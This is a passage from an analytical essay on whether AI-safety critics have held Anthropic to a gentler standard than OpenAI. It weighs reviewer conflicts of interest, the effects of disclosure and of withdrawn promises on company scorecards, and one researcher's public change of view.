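Three of Anthropic's early backers have ties to the Future of Life Institute. Jaan Tallinn co-founded it, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna made a gift to it. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. The panel included Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, and David Krueger, who founded Evitable. Evitable is one of the groups that Transformer expected to get little of the money Anthropic's staff give away. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether any reviewer favoured either company.

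The published comments don't seem to favour Anthropic. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, but the reviewers explicitly counted military work against only Anthropic. They criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school. They may have focused on Anthropic because it had entered national security work early.

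SaferAI disclosed that it had helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its safety framework, which ranked third in SaferAI's ratings. G42 is OpenAI's partner in a Gulf data centre project, so this tie is closer to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, designed the AI Lab Watch site. The funding of SaferAI and AI Lab Watch is less clear, and donor lists would help readers judge their independence.

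### What could distort the comparison

**Anthropic discloses more, which can work for or against it.** A long risk report gives critics more faults to find, but it also earns good marks from graders who reward openness. Openness alone does not explain Anthropic's lead in the index. Converting the published letter grades to points gives Anthropic an average lead of 0.45 across the six areas, and 0.42 when information sharing is left out. However, the graders relied mainly on public evidence in every area, so openness probably still gives Anthropic some advantage in the other five.

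Disclosure can hurt OpenAI in the same way. It was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how outside testing related to its own internal use of a model. It admitted that outsiders finished testing only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute's reviewers then urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier. Other companies may do the same or worse without disclosing it.

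Promises also distort the comparison, because a company that promises a pause and then withdraws the promise looks worse than one that never made it, even if both end up with the same policy. Critics can correct for this by judging each act against what the company promised and, separately, against a standard that applies to every developer. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite does badly on the first measure and about as badly as OpenAI's competitor clause on the second.

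Anthropic may also simply behave better than OpenAI. It supported SB 53 when OpenAI would not, and it scores somewhat higher on most of the scorecards. Criticizing it a little less for these reasons would not be a double standard. But judging by the scorecards, the difference in conduct has been modest since mid-2025, so it justifies only a modest difference in criticism.

### The claim that Anthropic gets too much criticism

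Some people think the bias is against Anthropic, because critics have limited time and prefer to spend it on a company that might change. The forum writer who published a list of requests for Anthropic gave this reason for choosing the company. If many critics think this way, the company that listens most will get more demands than its conduct warrants, and a company that ignores everyone will get fewer.

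One safety researcher wrote on his website that he had been too critical of Anthropic in particular. He used to point out that Dario Amodei, as he recalled, put the chance of something like human extinction at about 25% and was building superintelligence anyway. He now thinks that attacking people who hold true beliefs but don't act on them pushes them towards false beliefs, because it is easier to stop admitting the danger than to stop building. If people insist on making AI more capable, he would rather they did so at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as his second choice.

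His argument is a good reason not to punish Amodei for being candid about the danger. It is a much weaker reason to go easy on what Anthropic does, and it doesn't excuse the letter to Congress, where the company's fault was a lack of candour. He also said that, as far as he knew, OpenAI had no safety team. That looks doubtful, since the index's reviewers credited OpenAI with a stronger record of safety research than most of its rivals.

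The retraction is still evidence of how scrutiny can soften. He explained his reasons and gave no sign of fearing for a grant or a job. If he now forgives Anthropic for things he would condemn in OpenAI, to encourage honesty, he is applying a double standard, though deliberately and publicly.

The claim that critics are too hard on Anthropic fits 2026 better than earlier years, when they asked little of the company. In 2026 it drew heavy criticism over the RSP, its letter to Congress and its draft federal bill, and in each case critics had good grounds in its own documents.

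### Which version of the charge survives

The claim that criticism was too mild for Anthropic's conduct is strongest for 2024 and 2025, when safety people were often angry at Anthropic but asked little of it. They accepted vague assurances about its plans for the frontier, welcomed a letter on SB 1047 that stopped short of endorsing the bill, and did little to press for a stronger Trust. There is too little comparable conduct before 2024 to judge, partly because neither company's secrecy agreements were public.

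The stronger claim, that people judged Anthropic more gently than OpenAI for similar conduct, has not held up as a general rule in any year. It is most plausible for 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI faced an organized campaign over who controlled it, while Anthropic received requests for documents. At least part of that difference was fair, because OpenAI's conduct was worse in some ways and it got a clearly lower grade on the first scorecard.

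The evidence from 2026 is mixed and leans slightly against the charge. Anthropic drew more anger than OpenAI for tying its safety rules to competitors, and people who had previously praised Anthropic immediately and severely criticized its draft bill. The main exception is the first weeks after the July break-ins, but calling that a double standard would require comparing how the same critics reacted to both companies.
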